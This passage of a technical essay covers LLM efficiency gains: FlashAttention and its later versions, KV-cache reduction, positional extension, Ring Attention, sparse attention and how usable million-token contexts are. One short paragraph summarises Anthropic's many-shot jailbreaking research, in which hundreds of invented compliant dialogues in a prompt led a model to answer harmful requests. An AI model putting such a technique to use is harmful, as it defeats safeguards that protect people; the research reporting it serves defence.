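| TriviaQA | Facts | 82.9 | 82.7 |
| NaturalQuestions | Facts | 40.0 | 41.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 64.4 | 52.8 |
| MATH | Mathematics | 61.6 | 49.0 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 65.2 | 54.9 |

The sparse model has more total parameters than the dense model and far fewer active ones, but it only equals the dense model on facts and clearly beats it in mathematics and programming. The experiments on memorization would suggest almost the opposite. DeepSeek had increased the share of mathematics and code in its training text, which probably explains part of the difference. The choice of data can evidently outweigh a weakness in the architecture.

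The two models differed much more in the GPU time they took to train. Meta used 30.84 million GPU-hours, which would have occupied DeepSeek's 2,048 GPUs for about 21 months, even if they had been as fast as Meta's. DeepSeek-V3 took less than two months. Without sparsity and the other savings, a comparable model trained on a cluster of that size would probably have been out of date before it was finished.

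## FlashAttention: exact attention with less memory traffic

Unlike a mixture of experts, FlashAttention leaves the model's function unchanged. Dao and colleagues changed only the order in which a GPU computes attention. This made attention a few times faster, and the extra memory it needed grew in proportion to the length of the text instead of the square of the length.

### The table of scores

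A transformer layer runs attention several times side by side, each time with its own queries, keys and values. Each of these parallel copies is a head. For a text of *N* tokens, with *d* numbers in each query, key and value, one head computes:

S = QKᵀ  P = softmax(S)  O = PV

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, with one row per token. S is the *N* × *N* table of scores. The softmax function produces the weights in P by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by its row's total. O is the output.

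The inputs are much smaller than the table of scores. At 65,536 tokens and *d* = 64, the keys of one head take up 8.4 megabytes in 16-bit numbers, while the scores take up 8.6 gigabytes. The scores for 16 heads take up about 137 gigabytes, more than an 80-gigabyte GPU can hold, and P takes up the same amount again.

Standard code runs these steps as separate kernels. The first writes S to HBM, the second reads S and writes P, and the third reads P and writes the output. During inference, the program could save memory by processing one head at a time and discarding each head's matrices afterward. Saving memory is harder during training because backpropagation needs the attention weights in P again.

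### Softmax one block at a time

FlashAttention cuts the table into blocks that fit in SRAM, a technique called tiling, and never writes the whole table to HBM. Softmax makes this difficult because each weight depends on the total for its row, which includes scores that the program has not computed yet. Programs also subtract the largest score in the row before raising *e* to any power, because e⁸⁹ is too big for a 32-bit number. That largest score might be in the last block.

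The solution is to keep a running maximum and a running sum for each row, and to correct them when a larger score turns up. Suppose a token's scores are 1, 3, 2 and 5, the matching values are 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the program handles two at a time:

1. In the first block, the maximum is 3. The exponentials are e¹⁻³ = 0.135 and e³⁻³ = 1, so the sum is 1.135 and the weighted total of the values is 0.135 × 10 + 1 × 20 = 21.35.
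2. The second block raises the maximum to 5. The program multiplies both earlier results by e³⁻⁵ = 0.135, which gives 0.154 and 2.89.
3. It then adds the new exponentials, e²⁻⁵ = 0.050 and e⁵⁻⁵ = 1. The sum becomes 1.20 and the weighted total becomes 44.38.
4. Dividing the weighted total by the sum gives an output of about 36.9.

Applying softmax to all four scores at once gives the same result. After each block, the program can discard the individual scores and keep only the maximum, the sum and the weighted total. Maxim Milakov and Natalia Gimelshein described this way of computing softmax, often called online softmax, in 2018.

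The full program loads a block of keys and values into SRAM, goes through the queries block by block, and updates each output as in the example. Then it loads the next block of keys and values. All of this happens in a single kernel.

For training, FlashAttention saves the output and the final maximum and sum for each row. During backpropagation, it recomputes each block of scores from the queries and keys. Recomputing values was an old way to save memory that normally slowed training, but here it made training faster because the GPU could recompute a block on the chip faster than it could fetch it from HBM.

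### Memory traffic

Dao and colleagues also worked out how the traffic between HBM and the chip grows. Let *M* be how many numbers fit in SRAM. Ignoring constant factors, which the symbol Θ leaves out, the two methods move this many numbers:

- Standard attention: Θ(*Nd* + *N*²)
- FlashAttention: Θ(*N*²*d*² / *M*)

The second formula comes from counting passes over the queries. The keys and values contain about *Nd* numbers, so loading them in pieces of size *M* takes about *Nd*/*M* loads. The program reads all *Nd* numbers in the queries once per load, for a total of about *N*²*d*²/*M* reads.

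Both formulas grow with the square of the text's length, so FlashAttention reduces traffic by a factor of roughly *M*/*d*² at any length. With 100 kilobytes of SRAM, *M* is about 50,000 16-bit numbers, and the factor is about 12 for *d* = 64 and 3 for *d* = 128. These estimates are rough because the formulas leave out constant factors, but measured speedups were also smaller at *d* = 128.

The same paper proves that no exact method can have memory traffic that grows more slowly than FlashAttention's at every SRAM size between *d* and *Nd*. The proof uses the largest size, where the formula gives *Nd*, the traffic needed just to read the inputs. It therefore doesn't rule out a better method for some smaller size.

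The main test covered the forward and backward passes on an A100 GPU. It used the dimensions of GPT-2 medium, a 2019 OpenAI language model, with 64 texts of 1,024 tokens each.

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (billion operations) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| HBM traffic (gigabytes) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

Most of the extra arithmetic comes from the recomputation. Moving 40.3 gigabytes at 1.5 terabytes per second takes about 27 milliseconds, which is most of the standard code's running time.

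Results on other chips support this explanation. The speedup was larger on the RTX 3090, a desktop graphics card with slower main memory, and smaller on the T4, which has less SRAM and therefore needs smaller blocks.

FlashAttention sped up whole training runs by less than it sped up attention itself. Training GPT-2 medium on eight A100 GPUs took 6.9 days with FlashAttention, 11.5 days with Megatron-LM (NVIDIA's optimized training code), and 21 days with the HuggingFace library. All three versions reached about the same perplexity. BERT-large, which Dao and colleagues trained on texts of only 512 tokens, reached a target accuracy in 17.4 minutes instead of 20.

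### Time and memory at longer lengths

A second set of measurements shows the time and memory savings separately. It covers one attention layer with eight heads, processing 16 texts at once on a 40-gigabyte A100, and again includes both the forward and backward passes.

| Tokens per text | Standard memory | FlashAttention memory | Standard time | FlashAttention time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1,184 MB | 209 MB | 3.7 ms | 2.3 ms |
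| 4,096 | 17,024 MB | 836 MB | 50 ms | 30 ms |
| 16,384 | out of memory | 3,344 MB | – | 471 ms |
| 65,536 | out of memory | 13,376 MB | – | 7,493 ms |

At 4,096 tokens, FlashAttention was only 1.7 times as fast as standard attention but used a twentieth of the memory. With dropout and masking, which add more steps over the table of attention scores, it was 3.3 times as fast. When the text grows 16-fold, from 4,096 to 65,536 tokens, FlashAttention's memory use also grows 16-fold, but its running time grows 249-fold.

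The speedup is a constant factor, so it lets developers process somewhat longer texts in the same time. If attention takes up nearly all the running time, a threefold speedup allows texts about 1.7 times as long. The memory saving, by contrast, grows with text length. If the standard code's memory use kept growing at the same rate, it would need over four terabytes for this test at 65,536 tokens.

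Once memory is no longer the limit, time becomes the limit. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (Singh, 2026), a survey of attention methods, notes that attention's quadratic growth can still dominate the resources needed to run a model at 128,000 tokens.

### What models gained from longer texts

The first gains were in predicting text. Dao and colleagues trained GPT-2 small with three context windows and compared it with a Megatron-LM version limited to about 1,000 tokens:

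| Training code | Context window | Perplexity | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 1K | 18.2 | 4.7 days |
| FlashAttention | 1K | 18.2 | 2.7 days |
| FlashAttention | 2K | 17.6 | 3.0 days |
| FlashAttention | 4K | 17.5 | 3.6 days |

The model with a 4K context trained 30% faster than the Megatron-LM model and had a perplexity 0.7 lower, but nearly all of the perplexity improvement came from increasing the context to 2K.

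In a follow-up, Dao and colleagues trained larger models, built like GPT-3, on 400 billion tokens. Extending the context window from 2K to 8K lowered the perplexity of a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 5.45 to 5.24. Keeping the 2K window but roughly doubling the parameters to 2.7 billion lowered it to 5.02. Quadrupling the context thus reduced perplexity about half as much as doubling the parameters. Models with longer windows also did better on ChapterBreak, a test of identifying which passage follows a chapter break in a book.

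Longer inputs helped more with classifying long documents. The first paper extended the language model RoBERTa to accept longer inputs and measured its F1 score, which combines the share of correct labels the model finds with the share of its chosen labels that are correct. On hospital discharge summaries, the score was 52.8 with 512 tokens and 57.1 with 16,384. On cases from the European Court of Human Rights, it rose from 72.2 with 512 tokens to 80.7 with 8,192, then fell to 79.2 with 16,384.

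These improvements are useful, but they are not new capabilities, because the same kinds of model could already predict text and label documents from shorter extracts. The average document in both collections was under 2,400 tokens, so many of them would fit in a window much shorter than the longest one.

### How strong is the Path-X result?

The claim of "entirely new capabilities" rests on Path-X and a larger version, Path-256, which uses images of 256 by 256 pixels. Both are yes-or-no tests, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. A model could match FlashAttention's 61.4% on Path-X by reliably classifying only about 23% of the images correctly and guessing on the rest, which is hard to call a useful level.

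That score depended on the training procedure as well as the longer input. Dao and colleagues first trained the model on images of 64 by 64 pixels, then stretched its information about pixel positions to fit the larger images and trained it again. Another 200 passes through the Path-X training images added about four points, after which the model began to overfit, or learn the training images too closely.

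Transformers could already trace paths in images of 32 by 32 pixels, where the same kind of model scored 72.7% with either standard attention or FlashAttention. With FlashAttention, transformers beat chance for the first time on Path-X, whose images have 16 times as many pixels, though their accuracy was lower than on the smaller images. S4, a design without attention, had already beaten chance on Path-X.

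The Path-256 score of 63.1% came from block-sparse FlashAttention, which only approximates attention because it skips most blocks of the score table according to a fixed pattern. The same version scored only 56.0% on Path-X. Dao and colleagues point out that Path-256 has longer inputs than Path-X but relatively shorter paths, which makes a high score easier to get.

The FlashAttention paper reports no better-than-chance score on Path-256 for exact FlashAttention. Running time may be the reason. At 65,536 tokens, the attention layer in the earlier test fits comfortably in memory, but a forward and backward pass takes 7.5 seconds, compared with 0.05 seconds for the block-sparse version. If running time was the obstacle, solving Path-256 required reducing the amount of arithmetic, which exact attention can't do.

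Even after an out-of-memory error on Path-X, researchers with enough time or GPUs might still have managed to train a model with standard attention. A Path-X image of 16,384 tokens produces as many attention scores as 16 texts of 4,096 tokens. Standard attention used 17 gigabytes for those 16 texts, so one layer could probably have processed a single Path-X image on a 40-gigabyte GPU. A model with several layers would have had to store a set of score tables for each layer or recompute them, and training on one image at a time would have been slow.

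Path-X is therefore evidence that a transformer could learn from inputs that earlier transformers had failed to learn from, but it is weak evidence of a new capability if that means doing a task well.

### The memory saving came first

Six months before FlashAttention, Google researchers Rabe and Staats (2021) removed the quadratic memory requirement in *Self-attention Does Not Need O(n^2) Memory*. They used the same running maximum and sum, and also recomputed scores during backpropagation. They wrote that the research community seemed to have simply overlooked the trick. Many earlier papers had treated quadratic memory as a reason to replace exact attention with approximations.

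They tested the method on a single TPUv3, a Google AI chip with 16 gigabytes of memory. At 16,384 tokens, it cut the extra memory for one attention head, beyond the inputs and outputs, from 1 gigabyte to 17 megabytes when only reading a text, and from 2 gigabytes to 64 megabytes when also computing gradients. Standard attention ran out of memory at 65,536 tokens, while the new method handled just over a million with 256 megabytes of extra memory.

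The results matched standard attention to within about 2 parts in 10 million, and a small translation model trained equally well with either method. But at 16,384 tokens, the new method was about 13% slower at inference and 35% slower at computing gradients. Rabe and Staats suggest they saw no speedup because standard attention already balanced arithmetic and memory speed well on TPUs.

Dao and colleagues aimed to reduce memory traffic rather than peak memory use. Their program updates a single copy of the output after each block, while the earlier method keeps a partial output for every block and combines them at the end. They also derived the gradient formulas by hand, so the backward pass recomputes less. They say that on GPUs the earlier method is about as fast as standard attention or slightly slower, while theirs is two to four times as fast as standard attention.

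So an exact method that could fit Path-X in memory existed by December 2021. Its attention steps would probably have taken a few times as long as FlashAttention's. That would be an obstacle for someone running many experiments, but a laboratory could have overcome it by using more chips or waiting longer.

FlashAttention's speed changed the decision about how long a language model's context window should be. Megatron-LM could train with an 8K window, but Dao and colleagues found that its efficiency fell by a factor of 1.9 when the window grew from 2K to 8K. With FlashAttention, the drop was only 7%, and training at 8K ran 2.2 times as fast as with Megatron-LM.

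Very long texts are still slow to process with either method. Rabe and Staats's method took 45 seconds to run one attention head over a million tokens. At that rate, attention alone would take almost five hours on the same chip for a model with 24 layers of 16 heads. With a fourfold speedup, it would still take more than an hour.

### Versions for newer chips

The first version used only 25 to 40% of the A100's peak arithmetic speed. Later versions raised that share and then kept it high as the hardware changed:

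| Version | Chip | Main problem | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2022) | A100 | HBM traffic | 25–40% |
| 2 (2023) | A100 | Work divided poorly within the chip | 50–73% |
| 3 (2024) | H100 | Matrix units waiting for other steps | up to 75% |
| 4 (2026) | B200 | Exponentials and on-chip memory traffic | up to 71% |

*FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) addressed the first version's poor division of work, not the arrival of a new chip. An A100 has 108 separate processors, and the first version gave each head of each text to one of them. In large training runs with long texts, a GPU may handle only one text and about ten heads at a time, so most of the processors sit idle. The follow-up on long texts had already begun to split a single head's rows among many processors, which works because no row depends on another. Version 2 adopted this approach, reduced the arithmetic outside the matrix multiplications,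 and ran about twice as fast as version 1.

NVIDIA's H100 can multiply matrices and load data in the background while other parts of the chip do other work. Version 2 did not use this ability and reached only 35% utilization. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) therefore overlaps the steps. The H100 can do 989 trillion matrix operations per second but only 3.9 trillion exponentials. With *d* = 128, attention needs 512 matrix operations for each exponential, so the exponentials take about half as long as the matrix work. In version 3, one group of threads computes softmax while another multiplies matrices, and then they swap. In one test, this raised the speed from 570 trillion operations per second to between 620 and 640 trillion. With the other changes, version 3 reached 740 trillion.

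FlashAttention-3 can also use 8-bit numbers, which brings it close to 1,200 trillion operations per second. The 8-bit format rounds more coarsely, so the results differ slightly from those of 16-bit attention.

On the B200, a Blackwell chip, the exponential units did not speed up as much as matrix arithmetic. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) calculated in *FlashAttention-4* that for a block of 128 by 128 scores, the matrix work and the exponentials each take 1,024 cycles. FlashAttention-4 speeds up the exponentials by computing 10 to 25% of them with a polynomial on the chip's ordinary arithmetic units. The polynomial is off by at most 0.009%, far less than the error of up to 0.4% from rounding the result to BF16.

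Version 4 also skips some of the corrections in step 2 of the softmax example. It keeps the old maximum until a new score would require scaling by a factor of more than 256. The output is still correct because the sum and the weighted total use the same reference value, which cancels when the program divides one by the other.

These changes brought version 4 to 1,613 trillion operations per second on the B200. On the same chip, NVIDIA measured it at 3.6 times the speed of version 2 for the forward pass at 32,768 tokens. Version 3 does not run on the B200. Version 4 was at most 1.3 times as fast as NVIDIA's own attention library, and Zadouri and colleagues report that newer releases of that library use many of the same techniques and run at a similar speed.

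Little room remains for further gains of this kind. At 71% utilization, a program that used the same chip fully would be only 1.4 times as fast. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) already improves on version 4 by an average of 7.3% in one set of tests. The later versions all save time, but none changes how memory use grows with sequence length, as the first version did.

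## From thousands to millions of tokens of context

OpenAI's GPT-3 could take in about 2,000 tokens in 2020, and many models now accept a million. FlashAttention, released in between, explains only part of this growth. In January 2023, several months after releasing it, Dao and colleagues still described 2,000 tokens as the standard limit and called FlashAttention "just a step towards equipping models with long context".

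The table lists context windows as the developers announced them. The 2026 figures come from the developer documentation for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and from Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026).

| Date | Model | Context window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2,048 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 8,192, or 32,768 in a second version |
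| May 2023 | Claude (Anthropic) | 100,000 |
| February 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 1 million, at first for selected testers |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 10 million |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 1,050,000 |
| December 2026 | SubQ Savant (Subquadratic) | 4 million |

Most of the growth happened within about a year, and a million-token context window is still common among leading models. Two recent examples are Qwen4-Max, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-Max preview with a million-token context window* (2026), and Claude Fable 5.2, according to EconoTimes' *NEAR AI Catalog Entry Gives Claude Fable 5.2 a One-Million-Token Context Window* (2026). In November 2026, the American start-up Mirendil announced Fern, a model with a context window of up to 10 million tokens (Mirendil, 2026), but EconoTimes' *Mirendil Raises $1 Billion to Broaden Access to AI Research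 Tools* (2026) listed access to it as "coming soon".

### What FlashAttention accounts for

At a million tokens, the table of attention scores for a single head would take 2 terabytes in 16-bit numbers. No GPU can hold that, so exact attention at this length needs a program that works through the table in blocks. FlashAttention does this, and so does the slower method that Rabe and Staats published six months earlier.

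FlashAttention's speed accounts for much less of the growth in context length. A fourfold speedup at most doubles the length of text that can be processed in the same time, and going from 2,048 tokens to a million takes almost nine doublings.

Developers also had to store the KV cache, make models work at positions they had never seen in training, spread one text over many chips, and reduce the arithmetic. Researchers published important methods for the first three between May and October 2023, just before the million-token models appeared. Google has not explained in detail how Gemini 1.5 reached a million tokens, so nobody outside the company can know precisely how much each method contributed.

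### Fitting the KV cache in memory

FlashAttention avoids storing the attention scores, but the model still needs the keys and values of earlier tokens for as long as it keeps writing. The size of this cache in bytes is:

cache = 2 × layers × KV heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

The factor of 2 accounts for the cache holding both keys and values. KV heads are the heads with their own keys and values. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers and 8 KV heads with 128 numbers each, so at 16 bits every token takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes. A full 128K window (131,072 tokens) takes 43 gigabytes, and a million tokens would take 328 gigabytes.

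An H100 takes about 13 milliseconds to read a 43-gigabyte cache, and it must do so for every token it generates. Serving many users together lets them share each read of the parameters, but not of the cache, because each user has a different text and so a different cache.

Llama-3.1-70B has 64 query heads. In the original transformer, each would have had its own keys and values, and the key-value cache would be eight times as large. In 2019 Noam Shazeer proposed multi-query attention, in which all the query heads share one set of keys and values. This makes the cache as small as possible for a given head size, but lowers quality somewhat. Grouped-query attention, which Joshua Ainslie and colleagues at Google introduced in 2023, is a compromise in which each group of query heads shares one set. They showed that developers could convert an existing model to this method with about 5% of its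 original training compute. Llama-3.1-70B uses groups of eight query heads.

DeepSeek took another approach in 2024 with multi-head latent attention, which, as *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (2026) explains, projects the keys and values into a smaller "latent" form and stores that instead. In DeepSeek-V3, each layer stores 512 numbers per token, plus 64 that carry its position, in place of 32,768. Each head has a matrix W that turns the stored list c into a key. The program doesn't need to rebuild the key, though, because

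q · (Wc) = (Wᵀq) · c

It can transform the query q once and compare the result directly with every stored list.

| Model and method | Cache for 128K tokens |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, if every query head had its own keys and values | 344 GB |
| Llama-3.1-70B, grouped-query attention (as built) | 43 GB |
| Llama-3.1-70B, if it used multi-query attention | 5.4 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3, if every query head had its own keys and values | 524 GB |
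| DeepSeek-V3, latent attention (as built) | 9.2 GB |

A large enough cluster could hold any of these caches for one user. But a company using the original design to serve thousands of people at once would need several GPUs for each person, so the smaller caches mattered most for offering long context windows as a product.

### Positions the model has never seen

Attention alone does not account for word order, so a transformer needs a way to mark positions. Most current language models use rotary embeddings, which Jianlin Su and colleagues proposed in 2021. This method splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the model compares a query at position m with a key at position n, the effect of the rotations depends only on the distance m − n.

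The pairs rotate at different speeds. With 128 numbers per head and the usual settings, the fastest pair turns 57 degrees per token, while the slowest takes about 54,000 tokens to complete a circle. The slowest pair turns only 27 degrees over a training text of 4,096 tokens. Over 32,768 tokens it would turn 217 degrees, and most of those angles never occurred in training. Without further adjustment, the model's predictions become very poor soon after the text exceeds the training length.

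In 2023 Shouyuan Chen and colleagues at Meta found a simple remedy, position interpolation. To stretch a window from 2,048 tokens to 32,768, it divides every position by 16, which keeps all the angles within the range seen in training. The LLaMA models adapted within 1,000 steps of further training. But neighbouring tokens become harder to tell apart, because even the fastest pair now turns less than 4 degrees from one token to the next.

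YaRN, which Bowen Peng and colleagues published two months later, treats the pairs differently according to their speed. Fast pairs go through every angle many times during training, so YaRN leaves them alone. It slows the pairs that never completed a circle, and slows those in between by less. It also adjusts how sharply softmax favours the highest scores. Peng and colleagues extended Llama 2 to 128K this way, with a tenth of the training tokens that earlier methods needed.

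These methods let developers do most of their training on short texts, where attention takes little time. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 with a 4K window and then used YaRN to extend it to 128K. The extension took 119,000 GPU-hours, about 4% of the total.

Extending a model's context window doesn't guarantee that the model can use all of it. Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on texts of up to 256K tokens but advertises a context window about 40 times as long.

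### Spreading one text over many chips

Even with block-by-block attention, the layer outputs for a very long training text can exceed the memory of one chip. Ring Attention, by Hao Liu, Matei Zaharia and Pieter Abbeel (2023), divides the text among chips arranged in a ring:

1. Each chip computes attention between its own queries and its own keys and values.
2. At the same time, it sends those keys and values to the next chip and receives another block from the previous one.
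3. It adds the new block to its results by updating a running maximum, sum and weighted total, as FlashAttention does.
4. After one full circle, every query has been compared with every key, apart from any that the mask excludes.

Sending the blocks takes no extra time if each one is long enough. With c tokens per block and d numbers per token across all heads, a chip does about 4dc² operations on each block and receives 4dc bytes, so it does about c operations per byte received. An A100 can do 312 trillion operations per second, and a fast link to a neighbouring chip carries about 300 gigabytes per second, so blocks of roughly 1,000 tokens are long enough. Over a network carrying 12.5 gigabytes per second, blocks would need about 25,000 tokens.

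Singh classifies Ring Attention as exact attention because it changes only where the computation happens. The maximum text length grows in proportion to the number of chips, but the arithmetic still grows with the square of the length. Doubling both the number of chips and the text length therefore doubles the time attention takes. In February 2024, the month Google announced Gemini 1.5, Liu and colleagues used Ring Attention to train a 7-billion-parameter model on text and video of up to a million tokens.

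### Reducing the arithmetic

For each token it writes, a model like Llama-3.1-70B needs about 140 billion operations to apply its parameters, however long the text is. Attention adds about 2.6 million operations for every earlier token (4 × 80 layers × 8,192 numbers). Attention's total is 4% of the parameter work at 2,048 tokens, equal to it at about 53,000, and 19 times as much at a million. Reading a million-token prompt would take roughly 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 24 minutes on one H100 at peak speed. FlashAttention can bring a chip closer to that peak but can't reduce the number of operations.

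Sparse attention reduces the arithmetic by letting each token attend to only some of the earlier ones. DeepSeek Sparse Attention, released in September 2025, uses a small, low-precision "indexer" to quickly score every earlier token. The main attention step then uses only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens, or one in 64 when the context is 128K tokens long. DeepSeek cut its prices by more than half when it introduced the method. The indexer still compares every token with every earlier one, so the arithmetic remains quadratic in context length, though with a much smaller constant.

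DeepSeek's 2026 models shorten the list of cache entries before searching it. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a network that alternates between two kinds of attention layer. The first kind merges every 4 tokens' cache entries into one and reads only the most relevant merged entries. The second merges far more tokens into each entry and reads all the merged entries. In the smaller model, V4-Flash, the first kind reads 512 entries and the second merges 128 tokens at a time, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026). For a million-token text, the first kind therefore reads 512 of 250,000 merged entries, while the second reads about 7,800. Both also read the most recent tokens uncompressed.

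DeepSeek reports these figures for writing one token at a million tokens of context, relative to DeepSeek-V3.2, which already used sparse attention:

| Model | Arithmetic | KV cache |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10% | 7% |

V4 saves some of this memory by using one list as both key and value. The vLLM project, which makes software for running language models, says this cuts memory use by a factor of two. Overall, the V4 cache is about 2% of the size it would be with the kind of grouped-query attention Llama-3.1-70B uses. At that ratio, the 328 gigabytes for a million tokens would shrink to less than 7 gigabytes.

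The model has access to older text only in compressed form, as the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out, so it could miss details. This loss seems limited so far. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on texts of 8K to 1M tokens and found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro stayed closer to the leading models at 1M than two other large open models did.

Subquadratic replaced the indexer with a selection method whose computation grows linearly with the length of the text. The company reports that an attention layer in Savant needs 23 times less arithmetic than dense grouped-query attention at 128K tokens, and 575 times less at 4 million. It doesn't report the reduction relative to DeepSeek's sparse attention, which would be smaller. Savant takes 10.3 seconds to start answering a million-token prompt and 45 seconds for a 4-million-token prompt. That is 4.4 times as long,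 compared with 16 times if the delay grew purely quadratically.

Linear attention goes further and drops the growing cache. It replaces softmax with a simpler function, so the program can add all earlier keys and values into one table of fixed size. The work per token stays the same at any length, but the table has to compress the whole text, much like the state of a recurrent network. MiniMax-Text-01, a Chinese model from January 2025, uses linear attention in seven of every eight layers and has a claimed window of 4 million tokens. In *LongBench Pro* (2026) it scored 45.00, below most models with 128K windows. One model's result isn't enough to show whether linear attention caused the low score, but most hybrid designs keep some full-attention layers to guard against this weakness.

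Long prompts are still expensive. OpenAI doubles its input price for GPT-6 Astra on prompts above 272,000 tokens, so the longest prompt the model accepts, 922,000 tokens, costs about $18. If OpenAI still has the prompt cached from an earlier request, the price falls to a tenth.

### A gain that is hard to measure

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes puts methods that "unlock" long context windows, such as latent attention and YaRN, in a separate category. He classifies FlashAttention as an optimization for particular hardware, a kind of improvement that has a ceiling because a chip's utilization can't exceed 100%. He thinks the long-context methods are probably very important but isn't sure how to quantify them. He doubts they are worth as much as a hundredfold gain in training compute, but doesn't rule it out.

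Compute-equivalent gain doesn't suit this category, because no amount of extra training would let a model with a 2,000-token window compare two chapters that don't fit in it together. Byrnes's division also leaves out part of what FlashAttention did. It ran faster, which fits his description of an optimization, but it also needed less memory, so the same chip could handle longer texts, an effect he credits to the other category.

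### What models could do with longer texts

The best-known demonstration involves Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no text online. According to Google's technical report on Gemini 1.5 (2024), researchers gave the model a 500-page grammar, a word list and about 400 translated sentences, about 250,000 tokens in all. In human ratings, its translations into Kalamang scored about 5.5 out of 6, compared with 5.6 for a person who had studied the same materials. Its translations into English scored a little over 4, compared with the person's 5.5. Without the materials, the model scored close to zero.

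The longer window improved an ability that models with shorter windows already had in part. Garrett Tanzer and colleagues, who created the test in 2023, gave earlier models as much of the material as would fit. The models' best score for translating into Kalamang was 45.8 on chrF, which measures overlap with a reference translation, compared with 57.0 for the person.

The grammar book may also have mattered less than the demonstration suggests. In 2024 Seth Aycock and colleagues separated the book's explanations from its example sentences and found that almost all the benefit came from the examples. They got comparable results by training a conventional translation model on those sentences. Long context was more convenient because it required no training.

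Long windows also let users put far more worked examples in a prompt. GPT-3's window had room for a few dozen at most. Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, 2024) used hundreds or thousands and found large gains on many tasks. Given enough examples, though not just a few, a model could learn a rule that contradicted its training, such as swapped labels for positive and negative reviews. The results were often comparable to retraining the model on the same examples.

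The same ability created a new security problem. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anthropic researchers filled prompts with invented dialogues in which an assistant complied with harmful requests. Five dialogues had no effect, but with 256, the model reliably complied too. The attack had been impractical with short context windows.

Google reports giving Gemini 1.5 Pro the entire 746,152-token codebase of JAX, a numerical computing library. The model located a core function from a description of it. A programmer's search tool might have done this too, and coding agents now routinely search a repository and open only the files they need. But a longer window helps agents remember what they have already tried. Mirendil describes 10 million tokens as enough for days of an agent's work.

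An alternative to a longer window is to let the model keep notes and search its earlier context windows when the current one fills up, a feature described in the launch announcement for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. A very long window also doesn't by itself make a model better at programming. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, Subquadratic lists Savant at 66.4% and Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 at 71.0%.

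### How much of the window is usable

A model may accept a long text without being able to use all of it. According to *Beyond Context Length* (2026), the 2024 test suite *RULER* found that the effective context window of most models was rarely more than half the claimed one. Since then, models have become much better at finding specific passages. One common test hides eight very similar requests in a long conversation and asks the model to reproduce the reply to a particular one. Anthropic's scores at a million tokens were 18.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and 78.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, according to AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context*. By September 2026, OpenAI had reported 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra on texts of 512K to 1M tokens.

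The tests by Huang and colleagues in May 2026 also covered other skills, including answering questions, reasoning and understanding code. Extending the range of lengths from 128K to 1M tokens lowered the models' overall scores by 24.3% on average. Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 8.5%, while the worst model lost 60.5%. Scores fell most on finding passages and answering questions. They held up well on learning from examples, where two leading models scored about 98 out of 100 over the full range.

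Gemini 3.1 Pro's retrieval score fell from 85.0 for lengths up to 128K to 49.7 for lengths up to 1M. Both figures are averages over lengths starting at 8K, so its average between 128K and 1M must have been about 45. GPT-5.2's score fell further, from 88.2 to 47.3, partly because the testers cut the middle out of any text that was too long for a model. GPT-5.2's window holds only 400,000 tokens, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding*.

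Tasks that require more than finding a passage can become difficult well before the context window is full. In *NoLiMa* (2025), Ali Modarressi and colleagues wrote questions that shared almost no words with the relevant sentence, so a model had to work out the connection. At 32K tokens, 11 of 13 models scored less than half what they had on short texts, although their developers had claimed windows of at least 128K.

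*CL-bench* (2026) tests whether models can learn new material from a text and apply it. Most models solved about 25 to 35% of the tasks with texts of up to 4,000 tokens, but only 5 to 10% with texts of 32,000 or more. Longer texts also contain more to learn, so length may not explain the whole drop. For many models, more reasoning before answering helped most on the longest texts.

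## Cheaper inference and long chain-of-thought reasoning

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, before it answers. Each token a transformer writes gives it another pass through its layers. Researchers had known since 2022 that language models solve more problems when a prompt asks them to work step by step. With o1, announced in September 2024, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a model to write long chains of thought and use them well.

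The cost of generating text affects both the training and the use of a reasoning model. During reinforcement learning, the model attempts every practice problem many times, and each attempt, or rollout, is a long chain of thought. Once trained, the model uses far more tokens for each answer than a direct reply would take. Token prices fell steeply in the eighteen months before o1, which raises the question of whether reasoning models were feasible only once inference became cheap.

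### What o1 and R1 could do

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compared o1 with GPT-4o on the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest high-school mathematics students in the United States. GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the problems and o1 solved 74.4%. o1's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with longer chains of thought, but each further gain of the same size required multiplying the compute again.

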